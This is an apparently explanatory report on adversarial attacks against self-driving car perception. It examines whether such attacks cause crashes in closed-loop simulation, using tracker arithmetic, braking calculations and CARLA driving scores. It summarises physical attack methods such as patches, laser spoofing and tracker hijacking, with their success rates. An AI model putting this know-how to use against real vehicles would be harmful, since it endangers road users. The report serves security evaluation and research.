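# Do attacks on a self-driving car's perception cause crashes? The evidence from closed-loop simulation

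## How a driving system turns sensor data into braking and steering

An automated vehicle uses software to read its sensors, identify what is on the road, and operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Perception is the part of the software that converts their readings into a description of the surroundings, including cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. It depends on neural networks, and someone who knows how a network works can often make it produce a wrong output by slightly changing its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. On the road, the change might be a sticker that makes a detector miss a stop sign.

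One paper in 2017 argued that nobody needed to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for automated vehicles, but in 2018 two others demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a survey, recounts this history and reviews 53 papers from the five years to 2021, most of them on perception. It also explains that fooling a network does not necessarily change how the car drives, because the missed object may be too far away to affect braking, or a later part of the software may tolerate the error. It calls this gap between a wrong output and a wrong manoeuvre the "AI-to-system semantic gap".

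What lies in that gap is the rest of the driving stack, the complete software from sensing to control.

### One pedestrian, six modules

Most attack studies deal with a modular stack, in which separate programs each do one job and pass on the result. *Architecture 1.0*, the design document for the open-source stack Autoware, describes a typical layout. Localization estimates the car's position from sensor data and a map. Perception takes that estimate, along with the sensor data and the map, and passes its output to planning. Planning feeds control, which drives the vehicle.

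Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side of the car's path steps off the kerb and crosses at 1.25 metres per second.

**Detection** turns a camera image or LiDAR scan into a list of boxes, each with a class, position, size and confidence score. One box might mark a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, so an attacker can hide the pedestrian just by lowering the box's score below that threshold.

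**Fusion** combines data from all the sensors into one list of objects. A camera is good at telling a pedestrian from a post and LiDAR is good at measuring distance, so the combined entry for an object can be better than either sensor's alone. Some systems merge the bounding boxes detected from each sensor, while others feed data from both sensors into a single network.

**Tracking** links the boxes of successive frames and passes on each object's identity and velocity, for example object 17 moving left at 1.25 metres per second. A tracker starts a track only after several detections and drops it only after several misses.

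**Prediction** passes on where object 17 will probably be over the next few seconds. At this pace, the pedestrian will reach the middle of the car's path in 4 seconds, at the same time as the car.

**Planning** outputs a trajectory, a series of future positions with a speed for each. To stop 5 metres short of the pedestrian, the car must brake over 35 metres, which takes a gentle deceleration of about 1.4 metres per second squared.

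**Control** compares the trajectory with the car's actual position and speed and passes on commands for steering, throttle and brake.

If the detector had missed the pedestrian until the car was 15 metres away, the car would have had only 10 metres for the same stop and would have needed to decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. That is hard braking, but a car can do it on a dry road. Missing the same number of frames at 80 metres would have changed nothing.

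Real driving systems also have paths that bypass the object detector. Autoware's perception runs obstacle segmentation alongside its detector, so an object the detector misses may still reach the planner as an unclassified obstacle.

### End-to-end driving agents

An end-to-end agent replaces most of this chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to driving. It may have no list of objects to inspect and no separate tracker to keep following an object when detections are missed. The network learns from examples which images go with which manoeuvres.

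Few of these agents consist only of a neural network. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the code of nine open-source agents from a public competition. All nine use camera images, and three also use LiDAR. Some networks output steering, throttle and brake directly, but six predict waypoints, which are points on the path the car should follow, spaced so that they also imply a speed. A conventional PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller then converts the waypoints into commands, correcting according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, if the waypoints point too far from the next target on the route, a rule based on satellite positioning steers the car towards the target instead. An attacker can therefore fool the network without changing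 the car's steering.

Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems were mostly modular, because modular systems are easier to debug and allow engineers to add hard-coded safety rules, and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstration. The company comma.ai now ships an end-to-end model to ordinary drivers, and open-source stacks offer such models alongside their older modules. However, much of the research on attacks concerns modular systems, and its results do not necessarily apply to end-to-end ones.

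### Open loop and closed loop

If a car drives past a stop sign at a steady 10 metres per second while its camera records 10 frames per second, the last 40 metres before the sign fill 40 frames. If an attacker has put a sticker on the sign and the detector misses the sign in 24 of those frames, the attack success rate is 60 per cent. This is an open-loop result because the detector's output does not affect the recorded video, so frame 20 is the same whether or not the detector found the sign in frame 19.

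If the same detector runs in a moving car and finds the sign in a few of the early frames, the tracker starts a track and the planner begins to brake. From then on, the car's position differs from that of the car that recorded the video. If it brakes evenly to a stop over the same 40 metres, it takes 8 seconds instead of 4, and the detector receives 80 frames instead of 40. The sign also appears at different sizes and angles than in the video, and the sticker may work better or worse at those sizes and angles. This kind of test is called closed-loop because the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next.

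The car may stop properly despite the 60 per cent score. If the misses fall together in the last stretch, however, it may brake, stop detecting the sign, speed up again and cross the line. The share of missed frames does not distinguish these cases because it does not reflect the order of the misses or the car's response. The car's response also matters in steering. As a patch on the road pushes the car sideways, the patch may move out of the camera's view, which gives the car a chance to recover.

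### What an attack does to the description of the road

Perception attacks differ in what they do to the information that reaches the planner, and the effect largely determines which accident is possible.

*Hiding an object* removes a pedestrian, vehicle or sign from the system's list of objects. This can cause a collision or, if the object is a sign, a traffic violation. The detector generally has to keep missing the object, because the tracker can retain it through brief misses and other sensors may still detect it.

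*Inventing an object* usually causes needless braking, or leaves the car standing behind a phantom obstacle and blocking the street. The effect depends a good deal on how far away the phantom appears. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey that traces errors from the sensor to the vehicle's motion, examines a fake lead vehicle that an attacker creates with laser pulses. To trigger hard braking directly, the phantom must appear very close, and placing one within 5 metres is difficult against modern LiDAR and robust detectors. A moving phantom at medium range is more practical, and the later modules make its effect worse instead of correcting the error. The tracker follows the phantom, the prediction module extends its path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict.

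*Shifting an object* leaves it on the list of detected objects but with a wrong position, size or velocity. The self-driving car can swerve or stop because a parked car seems to drift into its lane, or hit the car ahead because that car seems to drift out of the lane. Attacks on lane detection also belong to this category, since a displaced lane line can make the car steer across the real one.

An attack can *slow the computation* without making its result wrong. For example, detectors commonly remove duplicate boxes in a step that takes longer when there are more candidates, so an attacker can fill an image with patterns that yield thousands of them. The correct result then arrives late, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels another metre for every tenth of a second of delay. Autoware's *Architecture design* treats low latency as desirable but predictable latency as essential,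 and such an attack makes latency unpredictable.

Attackers can produce these effects in several physical ways. They can fix a printed patch or sticker to a sign, a vehicle, a wall or the road, or project an image or a spot of light onto such a surface, which leaves no trace. They can fire laser pulses into a LiDAR so that it reports false points or loses real ones. They can also build an object whose shape produces both misleading reflections and misleading images, jam a radar with radio signals, or corrupt a sensor's readings with electromagnetic interference. Of the perception papers that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 60 per cent concern cameras and 21.5 per cent LiDAR.

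### The simulators

Testing such attacks on public roads would be irresponsible, and using a complete automated car on a test track is expensive. Most closed-loop studies therefore connect driving software to a simulator, which renders the scene, produces the sensor data and moves the virtual car according to the software's commands.

CARLA is the simulator that appears most often in the rest of this report. According to ARA, an engineering company that worked on its graphics, the Computer Vision Center in Spain and the Embodied AI Foundation in California developed it. It is free and open source, and it simulates cities, highways, traffic, pedestrians and weather, with virtual cameras, LiDARs and radars. It also supplies the true position of everything in the scene, so researchers can compare what the driving software detected with what was there. CARLA hosts the CARLA Leaderboard, the competition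 from which Wong and colleagues took their agents. The scoring criteria include how much of a route an agent completes and how often it leaves its lane.

CARLA is still being developed, and studies lag behind it. The current version in CARLA's documentation is 1.0, which uses the game engine Unreal Engine 5.8 and can run Autoware in closed loop. Wong and colleagues used version 0.9.10, which dates from September 2020 according to CARLA's release history. A newer graphics engine changes what the virtual camera records, so it may also change how a patch affects a detector.

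LGSVL, later renamed SVL Simulator, came from the American research laboratory of LG Electronics. It runs on the Unity game engine and connects to both Apollo and Autoware.Auto, which made it a natural choice for testing attacks on a full modular stack. LG suspended active development on 1 January 2022 and promised to keep the simulator's web service running only until 30 June. The company told the Autoware Foundation (2022) that it had directed its engineers to work on areas of more strategic importance to the business. The source code remains online, but the last release, 2021.3, needs the web service to download maps and vehicles and to launch simulations, and LG did not publish the code for that service. Volunteers behind *SORA SVL* began a local replacement. Anyone who wants to repeat an LGSVL experiment today has to use such a replacement or switch to another simulator.

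MetaDrive is a much lighter program that runs fast on modest hardware, though its images are plainer than CARLA's. Quanyi Li, Zhenghao Peng, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published it in 2021 for research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error over a great many trials. MetaDrive assembles road networks automatically from standard pieces. Its code is open source, and openpilot's developers provide a connection to it.

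### The driving software

The programs under test differ in how much of the driving they do. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (driving anywhere without a human). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a driver watches, ready to intervene. A Level 4 system needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions.

Apollo is an open-source, modular driving platform from the Chinese technology company Baidu that aims at Level 4. Baidu launched version 10.0 on 4 December 2024 (Gabriella, 2024, *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*). The latest version in Apollo's release notes is 11.0, which upgraded a perception design that combines a bird's-eye view of the scene with a map of which spaces are occupied. An attack that hid a car from an older version's detector may fail against this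 one, or the attacker may need a new patch.

Autoware has a similar scope. The Japanese company TIER IV has led its development since the first release in 2015, according to a statement in Pipeline, and a foundation with members from industry and research now supports it. Autoware Foundation's *News* dates the release of version 2.0 to 2 November 2026 and that of AutoE2E, an end-to-end model, to 11 November. Version 2.0 adds AI planning beside the rule-based stack, which remains the default. It is designed so that several generators propose trajectories and a selector checks them and picks one, but in 2.0.0 the selector does not yet run and the user chooses one generator at launch.

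openpilot, from comma.ai, is a Level 2 system that people install in their own cars. It runs on a small device behind the windscreen and sends steering, accelerator and brake commands to the car. Its design has changed more than that of the other two. Since 2021 comma.ai has shipped models that it trained end to end and that do not follow lane lines, and in *openpilot 0.11* it describes a driving model that learned entirely inside a learned simulator, a neural network that generates driving video. The model still outputs lane lines and the position of the car ahead, but the lane lines serve only for display, and the data on the car ahead serve otherwise only as a fallback. An attack on openpilot's lane-line output that would once have steered the car would now alter a picture on the screen.

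## What counts as success: detector scores, crash rates and what surveys found

Published results use both component-level metrics, which measure the output of one module, such as the detector, and system-level metrics, which measure what the vehicle does. An attack that alters only the lane lines on openpilot's screen succeeds completely if researchers score the lane-line output, but fails completely if they score the steering.

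### Scores for a detector

Studies compute the attack success rate, a common component-level metric, in different ways. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the drop in the number of vehicles a detector finds when images are attacked, divided by the number it finds in clean images. If the detector finds 400 vehicles in clean images and 100 in attacked ones, the rate is 75 per cent. Shen and colleagues use the share of frames in which the detector misses a stop sign, and also the highest such share in any 50 consecutive frames. An attack that hides the sign only in the last 50 of 100 frames scores 50 per cent on the first measure and 100 per cent on the second.

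A high attack success rate does not show that the attacker's careful design caused the misses. Li and colleagues put patches on a car in the CARLA simulator and ran YOLOv5, a widely used camera detector, on the images. In one simulated town, a patch with a random pattern had a success rate of 75.4 per cent, and the optimised patch had a rate of 86.5 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from covering part of the car, which an ordinary poster might also do.

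Average precision, the other standard score, reflects both false boxes and missed objects. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the mean of precision over all levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over object classes. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

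A predicted box matches an object if the two overlap enough, usually measured by intersection over union, which is the area or volume the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total they cover together. Li and colleagues require 0.5 for cars in camera images, while the standard for cars in KITTI, a dataset of recorded drives in Germany, is 0.7. If a detector gets the size of a 4-metre car exactly right but places it 75 centimetres too far forward, the boxes share 3.25 metres of a combined 4.75, or 0.68. Under the KITTI standard, this counts as both a missed car and a false detection, though the error would hardly affect a planner approaching the car from 40 metres away.

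The two scores can also conflict on the same images. With the older detector YOLOv3 in another town, Li and colleagues' random patch had an attack success rate of 65.8 per cent, yet average precision fell only from 99.3 to 95.9. This is probably because the patch lowered the confidence of the boxes without removing them. A low-confidence box still counts towards average precision if it ranks above the false ones, but a driving stack discards it.

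### Scores for a vehicle

The collision rate is the share of runs in which the vehicle hits something. A run can be a whole route, one junction or one planned path, so rates from different studies are seldom comparable. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the vehicle breaks a traffic rule. For stop signs, Shen and colleagues also record whether the car stops at all and how far it passes the line, because a car that stops two metres past the line has still committed a violation.

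Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the vehicle covers before it gets stuck, leaves the route or runs out of time. It shows harm that a collision rate misses, such as when a car stops behind a phantom obstacle and never moves again.

Time to collision is the distance to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. For the car in the earlier example, which moves at 10 metres per second and first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, it starts at 1.5 seconds and dips to about 1.4 seconds as the car brakes to a stop 5 metres short. If a near miss is defined as a run without contact in which time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds, this run counts, but with a threshold of 1 second it does not. The measure also misses some dangers. A car that follows two metres behind a truck at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its time to collision is infinite, even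 though it could not stop in time if the truck braked hard.

A recovery is a return to safe driving after an attack has changed the vehicle's behaviour. A run without a crash may include a recovery, in which the car drifts towards the next lane and steers back, or the car may never have drifted at all. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by recording the vehicle's motion throughout the run. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), which tested two end-to-end agents in CARLA, measured the distance from the centre of the lane at every time step. When its camera images were blurred at every fourth step, the agent Transfuser kept slightly closer to the centre than without the attack (0.13 metres away on average, against 0.23) but still had three collisions. Steering and braking can fail separately, so a study that measures only one of them can miss the harm.

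### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard combines several outcomes in a single number for each route:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, as in version 1.0, the penalty starts at 1.0 and every infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. Sahu and colleagues give the version 1.0 factors as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

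In one of their runs, they added ghost objects to Transfuser's camera images along a 1,130-metre route. The car completed the route but ran one red light and had five collisions, all with vehicles, judging by the score. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6 and the red light multiplies it by 0.7, so the penalty is 0.6⁵ × 0.7 = 0.054. Multiplying that by a route completion of 100 gives a driving score of 5.4. Without an attack, the same agent scored 100 on this route.

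Very different drives can get the same score. A car that finishes the route after hitting one vehicle scores 60, and so does a car that drives faultlessly for 60 per cent of the route and then stops for good. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the overall score as the mean of the route scores, which generally differs from mean route completion multiplied by mean penalty.

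Multiplying penalties also rewards a car for stopping early. Suppose a car has covered 80 per cent of a route without an infraction and would hit two vehicles in the rest. If it stops, it scores 80, and if it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.36 = 36. CARLA's developers found that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, so they replaced the exponential penalty with a linear one. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* drops the product formula, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Under the older formula, an attack that permanently stops a car late in its route also looks mild.

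### Simulators without a closed loop

Many papers use CARLA without testing driving. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) presents AdvAD, a method for making patches that also fool detectors the attacker has not studied. AdvAD optimises each patch against two detectors at once. For the CARLA experiment, the researchers render patches on the rear or side panels of trucks, sample images from several viewpoints and feed the images to a detector. No planner receives the detector's boxes and no vehicle brakes, so CARLA is used only to produce images.

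The patches do reduce detectors' accuracy. On MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, mAP averaged 28.3 per cent over three detectors with an AdvAD patch, compared with 50.5 per cent with a plain white patch. One of those detectors was not used to optimise the patch, so the result is good evidence that the patch transfers between detectors, but it does not show whether a car driving behind the truck would hit it.

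A test with a moving car in a simulator may still not show whether an attack affects driving. Li and colleagues' target car drives through a simulated town while the detector processes 400 frames, but the detector's output changes nothing in the scene. They cite the gap between component errors and vehicle behaviour as a reason for their work, and they also report closed-loop collision rates. However, the attacker in those runs is a hostile driver in another vehicle, so the patches are never tested on a driving agent.

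### What the surveys counted

Shen and colleagues counted how often researchers had tested attacks and defences at system level, meaning on a whole vehicle or complete driving software. Their tables contain 63 entries (54 attacks and 9 defences) from 53 papers, because some papers appear under more than one component. Sixteen entries (25.4 per cent) include a system-level evaluation, and the other 47 test only the component. The share is only 7.4 per cent for camera object detection, the most studied component. No stop-sign attack had been tested at system level until Shen and colleagues ran three on PASS, their own test platform. Two of the three never caused a violation.

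The same survey reports that all of the attack papers on drones and 94 per cent of those on speech and speaker recognition tested the whole system. Part of the difference is due to money and effort, since a suitable automated car costs about 250,000 dollars by the survey's estimate, and connecting an attack to a simulator takes considerable engineering.

The survey drew on a search of all papers from leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics between 2017 and 2021, plus a few well-known works from elsewhere. It excluded attacks that change pixels digitally without explaining how to do so on a road, and attacks on algorithms that driving systems do not use. Papers on these excluded attacks seldom include a driving test, so the share of all published attacks tested at system level was probably below 25.4 per cent. The survey's definition of a system-level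 test is also fairly generous, since it includes tests on real cars in which the attacked software controls only the steering.

In a later revision of their survey, which follows sensor errors through a graph of the software, Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against sensor fusion. With fusion, a second sensor may still detect what the first has lost. The survey covers 121 papers on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They searched named conferences and journals for 2015 to 2025 and added other publications they judged relevant, but left out end-to-end driving.

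These counts do not show a trend because they measure different things. A test with sensor fusion may measure only the detector's output, and a closed-loop test may use a single camera, so 4 of 59 does not mean that the field became worse after 2021. A missing test also does not show that an attack is harmless. Each study counts equally, whether it included one simulated approach or hundreds.

Sahu and colleagues list three earlier attacks on complete driving models, two tested on recorded data and one in closed loop without traffic. Their list omits the 2025 paper by Wong and colleagues, which tested attacks on agents from the CARLA Leaderboard.

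### Detection accuracy and planned collisions

Few studies measure both kinds of score on the same attack. One that does is *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021), which tested attacks on Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, two detectors that estimate distance by comparing images from a pair of cameras. For each setting, the team altered the images from 600 KITTI scenes and ran the detector on them. A second network identified moving objects, and a third set suitable speed limits. A standard path planner then had to reach a goal 15 metres away, in the same lane or an adjacent one.

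The team recorded how often the planner found any path, and how many of those paths led to a collision. The safe driving rate is the share of all scenes in which the planner found a collision-free path. The table shows this rate for lane keeping, beside the detector's average precision at KITTI's moderate difficulty. One attack changes every pixel slightly, which requires access to the car's image data. The other inserts a small patch into the part of the image the car is heading towards.

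| Detector and attack | Average precision (%) | Safe driving rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, every pixel changed slightly | 53.0 → 14.5 | 95.8 → 96.0 |
| DSGN, patch | 53.0 → 50.8 | 95.8 → 95.8 |
| Stereo R-CNN, patch | 38.2 → 35.2 | 95.3 → 54.7 |

A larger loss of precision did not mean a larger loss of safety. The pixel attack destroyed most of DSGN's precision without making its planned paths less safe, whereas the patch barely affected Stereo R-CNN's precision but cut its safe driving rate by over 40 points. The difference came from where the false boxes appeared. The pixel attack mostly created ghost objects beside the road, where the car would not go, while the patch could put one in the lane. Covering the roadside in the images with the texture of the road surface removed the ghosts there, which supports this explanation.

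The paper's description of precision and safety as "decoupled" is a little too strong for the pixel attack. As the attack on Stereo R-CNN grew stronger, both deteriorated, and the collision rate in lane changes to the right rose from 3.3 to 11.3 per cent. The drop in precision correctly indicated that safety had worsened, but it was a poor guide to how much.

The patch's main effect on Stereo R-CNN was also to stop the planner from finding a path, rather than to cause collisions. The planner found a path in 57.5 per cent of scenes, down from 96.4 per cent, while the share of planned paths with a collision rose from 1.1 to 4.7 per cent. Out of 600 scenes, that is roughly 16 collisions instead of 6, and over 230 more scenes without a path. The paper treats a planning failure as a safety risk. A car without a path would probably brake, which is dangerous in fast traffic but only a nuisance on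 a quiet street.

The design was open-loop. The planner made one plan per scene from recorded images, and the car never moved and saw the scene from a new position. A car at 25 km/h takes about two seconds to cover 15 metres, during which it would receive about 20 new images at 10 frames per second. A ghost that appeared in only one of them might never affect the brakes, but an attack that persisted could do more damage than a single plan shows. The team chose recorded scenes because they wanted real camera images and considered existing simulators hard to customise or incompatible with real datasets.

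### Baselines and small samples

Self-driving cars also crash when nobody is attacking them, so an attack's effect is the crash rate under attack minus the rate for the same software on the same routes, in the same traffic and weather, with no attack. In Li and colleagues' hostile-driver experiment, one agent that had learned to drive by trial and error collided in 34 per cent of runs in ordinary traffic and in 81 per cent when another vehicle tried to cause a crash, so the hostile vehicle added 47 percentage points.

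The stereo-vision study also tested the planner with the true position of every object, which allows a finer division of its failures by cause. For lane changes to the right, the planner failed to produce a safe path in 18.5 per cent of scenes when DSGN was under a moderate pixel attack. It failed in 14.8 per cent even with perfect information, and the detector's ordinary errors added 2.2 points, so only 1.5 points were due to the attack.

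Needless stops also need to be compared with an attack-free run. Interfuser, the other agent that Sahu and colleagues tested, drove so cautiously without an attack that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route. In several attacked runs it finished without an infraction and scored 100. The attacks may have made it less cautious, or the difference may be due to chance, since small changes in the car's motion alter the traffic around it. One route and one reported score per setting are too little data to tell which explanation is right.

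A patch study also needs an unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place as a control. Comparing it with a clean run shows the effect of covering part of the object, while any difference between it and the adversarial patch shows the effect of the attacker's design.

Even with the right baseline, a few runs are weak evidence. If a car's true crash rate under attack is p, the chance that it completes ten independent runs without a crash is (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent at p = 0.26, so ten crash-free runs are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 26 per cent, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. The bound falls to 9.5 per cent with 30 crash-free runs and to 3 per cent with 100. If a simulator repeats exactly the same run ten times, the runs are not independent and count as one observation.

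Small samples can also make a harmless attack look dangerous. If a car crashes in three of ten attacked runs and none of ten clean ones, the attack seems to cause a crash in 30 per cent of runs. But if the attack had no effect, three crashes spread at random over the twenty runs would all fall in the attacked group about one time in ten. With four crashes to none, the probability is about 4 per cent.

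## Calculating whether a perception error can reach the brakes

Arithmetic can show that some attacks on a detector cannot cause a crash. The inputs are the car's speed, its braking power, its camera's frame rate and the rule its tracker uses to drop an object. Unlike ten simulated runs, the calculation has no sampling error, but a wrong input can make the answer wrong.

### Braking distance and the system-critical range

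A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers

d = v²/2a

A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use 6.0 metres per second squared as a car's maximum deceleration and 3.4 as a safe one. At 35 mph, or 15.6 metres per second, the car needs 20 metres to stop at the maximum deceleration and 36 at the safe one. At 25 mph, it needs 10 and 18 metres. At 35 mph, each tenth of a second of delay between the camera image and the brakes adds 1.6 metres.

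A car travelling at 35 mph needs at least 20 metres to brake, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects a stop sign 15 metres away. Missing the sign at 100 metres does no harm, because the detector would probably miss it there without an attack. Wang and colleagues define the system-critical range as running from the minimum braking distance to the distance at which the detector only occasionally finds an unattacked sign. If the latter distance is 45 metres, the range at 35 mph is 20 to 45 metres.

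Suppose the camera takes 20 frames per second and the car approaches at a steady 35 mph. The car moves 0.78 metres per frame, so the last 45 metres take about 58 frames, 32 of them in the system-critical range. An attack that hides the sign in those 32 frames and fails in the other 26 succeeds in 55 per cent of frames, yet the car crosses the line.

The lower end of the range is less certain than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the car is still at full speed. A car that has braked gently since the 36-metre mark is still travelling at 8 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the line. At that speed it can stop in under 6 metres, so missing the sign at 10 metres still matters, because the car may release its brakes and drive across the line.

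The range is also more useful for stop lines than for collisions, because braking too late to stop can still make a collision less severe. A car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) that first detects a pedestrian 15 metres away cannot avoid hitting them, but full braking cuts the impact speed to 8 metres per second, which the pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

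Even within the system-critical range, a single miss rarely affects the plan, because the tracker fills the gap. Many trackers do this with a Kalman filter, which stores each object's estimated position and velocity and how uncertain they are. For every new frame, the filter first predicts where the object should be by moving it on at its last velocity. It then corrects the prediction with the detector's box:

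new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

K lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when engineers have configured the filter for noisy detections. If the detector finds nothing, the filter skips the correction and keeps the prediction.

If the detector misses a pedestrian for six frames, or 0.3 seconds, and they were walking at 1.25 metres per second, the filter moves their estimated position forward by 38 centimetres. This is right if they keep walking and a small error if they stop. If they stop and the detector misses them for 40 frames, the error could be 2.5 metres, and the car might plan a path through the place where they are standing.

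Trackers therefore start following an object after H consecutive detections and drop it after R consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI, an early version of Autoware, and 4 and 40 for a tracker from a research paper. With a large R, the car keeps planning around a hidden pedestrian for longer, but it also brakes for objects that are no longer there.

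### Six misses or forty

Suppose an attack makes the detector miss an object in 90 per cent of frames, independently in each frame. The probability that the detector misses the object in six given frames is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53. For 40 frames it is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.015.

A run of R misses can start at many points during an approach. If p is the miss rate, the average wait for such a run is (1 − p<sup>R</sup>) / ((1 − p)p<sup>R</sup>) frames. At a 90 per cent miss rate, this gives 9 frames for R = 6 and 667 frames for R = 40. At 20 frames per second, the waits are 0.4 seconds and 33 seconds, and a car at 35 mph covers over 500 metres in 33 seconds. The same attack would therefore make Apollo's tracker (R = 6) drop a stop sign almost at once, while the research tracker (R = 40) would nearly always keep it.

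The same formula gives the wait for a new track if the detection rate replaces p and H replaces R. The table shows average waits at 20 frames per second, again assuming independent frames.

| Miss rate | Track lost, R = 6 | Track lost, R = 40 | New track formed, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3 s | thousands of years | 1.5 s |
| 70% | 1.2 s | 3 days | 8.7 s |
| 90% | 0.4 s | 33 s | 9 minutes |
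| 98% | 0.3 s | 3.1 s | 3.7 days |

With Apollo's setting, the tracker follows the object about 81 per cent of the time at a miss rate of 50 per cent (first row), but only about 13 per cent of the time at a miss rate of 70 per cent (second row).

Real misses are not independent, because successive frames show the object at nearly the same distance and angle. If a detector misses the object in 90 of 100 frames but finds it in every tenth frame, the longest run of misses is nine, so a tracker with R = 40 never loses it. If all ten detections come first, 90 misses follow in a row and both trackers drop it.

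*AdvSerial* (2026) measured such runs while testing an adversarial pattern against pedestrian detectors mounted above a simulated junction. With YOLOv2, the median run was about 11 lost frames and the longest about 29. The median run would be long enough to delete a track at R = 6, but even the longest would be too short at R = 40. A camera on a moving car might produce different runs because its view changes faster.

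The order of hits and misses determines which half of the rule matters. *AdROD* (2026) tested physical attacks on stop signs and found that the detector saw the sign consistently from a distance. The patches worked only when the car was closer, and not in every frame. By then a track already existed, so the attack had to cause R misses in a row to remove it. At 35 mph, a car travels 5 metres in six frames and 31 metres in 40. To remove the track by the time the car is 20 metres from the line, unbroken misses would have to start 25 metres from the line with R = 6, or 52 metres from it with R = 40.

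Wang and colleagues measured the opposite pattern: detectors missed patched signs far away and found them close up. A track then has to form in time, which takes four frames, or about 3 metres of travel. The detector must start finding the sign reliably about 23 metres before the line for the car to stop with full braking, or 39 metres before it for a gentle stop.

### The 98 per cent estimate

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020). It uses a recommended setting of R = 60 for a camera with 30 frames per second, so a track survives two seconds without a detection. To erase an object, an attack must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues expressed this as a success rate of at least 59/60, or 98.3 per cent, and noted that no published attack came close to that rate.

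Later papers, including *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), repeat the number as a general requirement, but it applies to only one setting. With Apollo's R = 6, the same reasoning gives 5/6, or 83 per cent. Jia and colleagues said that deployed systems tend to use smaller values of R, and they also tested R = 5.

The estimate also assumes that the attack's failures are evenly spread. An attack that hides an object in 60 consecutive frames out of 200 deletes the track with a success rate of only 30 per cent. If failures occur at random, a rate of 98.3 per cent gives only a 36 per cent chance that any given 60 frames all succeed. A high success rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, because the attacker needs R consecutive missed detections at the right distance.

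Finally, the estimate covers only attacks that erase a box. Jia and colleagues derived it to motivate a different attack, called tracker hijacking. A patch on a car makes the detector replace the true box with a similar one shifted slightly to the side. The shifted box still overlaps the tracker's prediction, so the tracker assigns it to the same object. The Kalman filter then updates the object's estimated velocity as if the object had moved sideways.

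When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true place again, but the track has drifted too far to match it. The false track continues until R misses, and the real car has no track until it has been detected H times. So a parked car can seem to pull out into the road, or a car ahead can seem to leave the lane.

On 20 recorded clips with YOLOv3, the hijack needed two to three attacked frames on average, and with three it succeeded in nearly all cases. An attack that only erased boxes succeeded at most about 25 per cent of the time before R frames had passed. A large R makes erasure difficult, but it also makes a hijacked track last longer. With R = 60 at 30 frames per second, the false car remains for two seconds, during which the victim travels 31 metres at 35 mph.

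The team altered digital images, and the attack has proved hard to reproduce. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reran it against Apollo's tracker and found success rates of 24.8 per cent with three detectors and 8.3 per cent with a fourth. The paper attributes these results to the original method optimising everything at once, because making the detector report a false box conflicts with giving that box the right position and shape. Its own method adjusts position and shape only while the false box is present and the true one is gone. That method succeeded in 98.1 per cent of cases across four detectors and four trackers, after 2.8 frames on average.

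Ma and colleagues also put printed patches on the back of a real car, and the hijack worked in 77.5 per cent of recordings. They then injected the hijacked tracks into Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, at 20 and 40 km/h. The car stopped needlessly in 91 per cent of runs in which another car seemed to move into its lane, and crashed in 71 per cent of runs in which the car ahead seemed to move out of it. Neither happened without an attack. Because the tracks were injected, the stop and crash rates apply only after a successful hijack, and the chance of that comes from the recordings.

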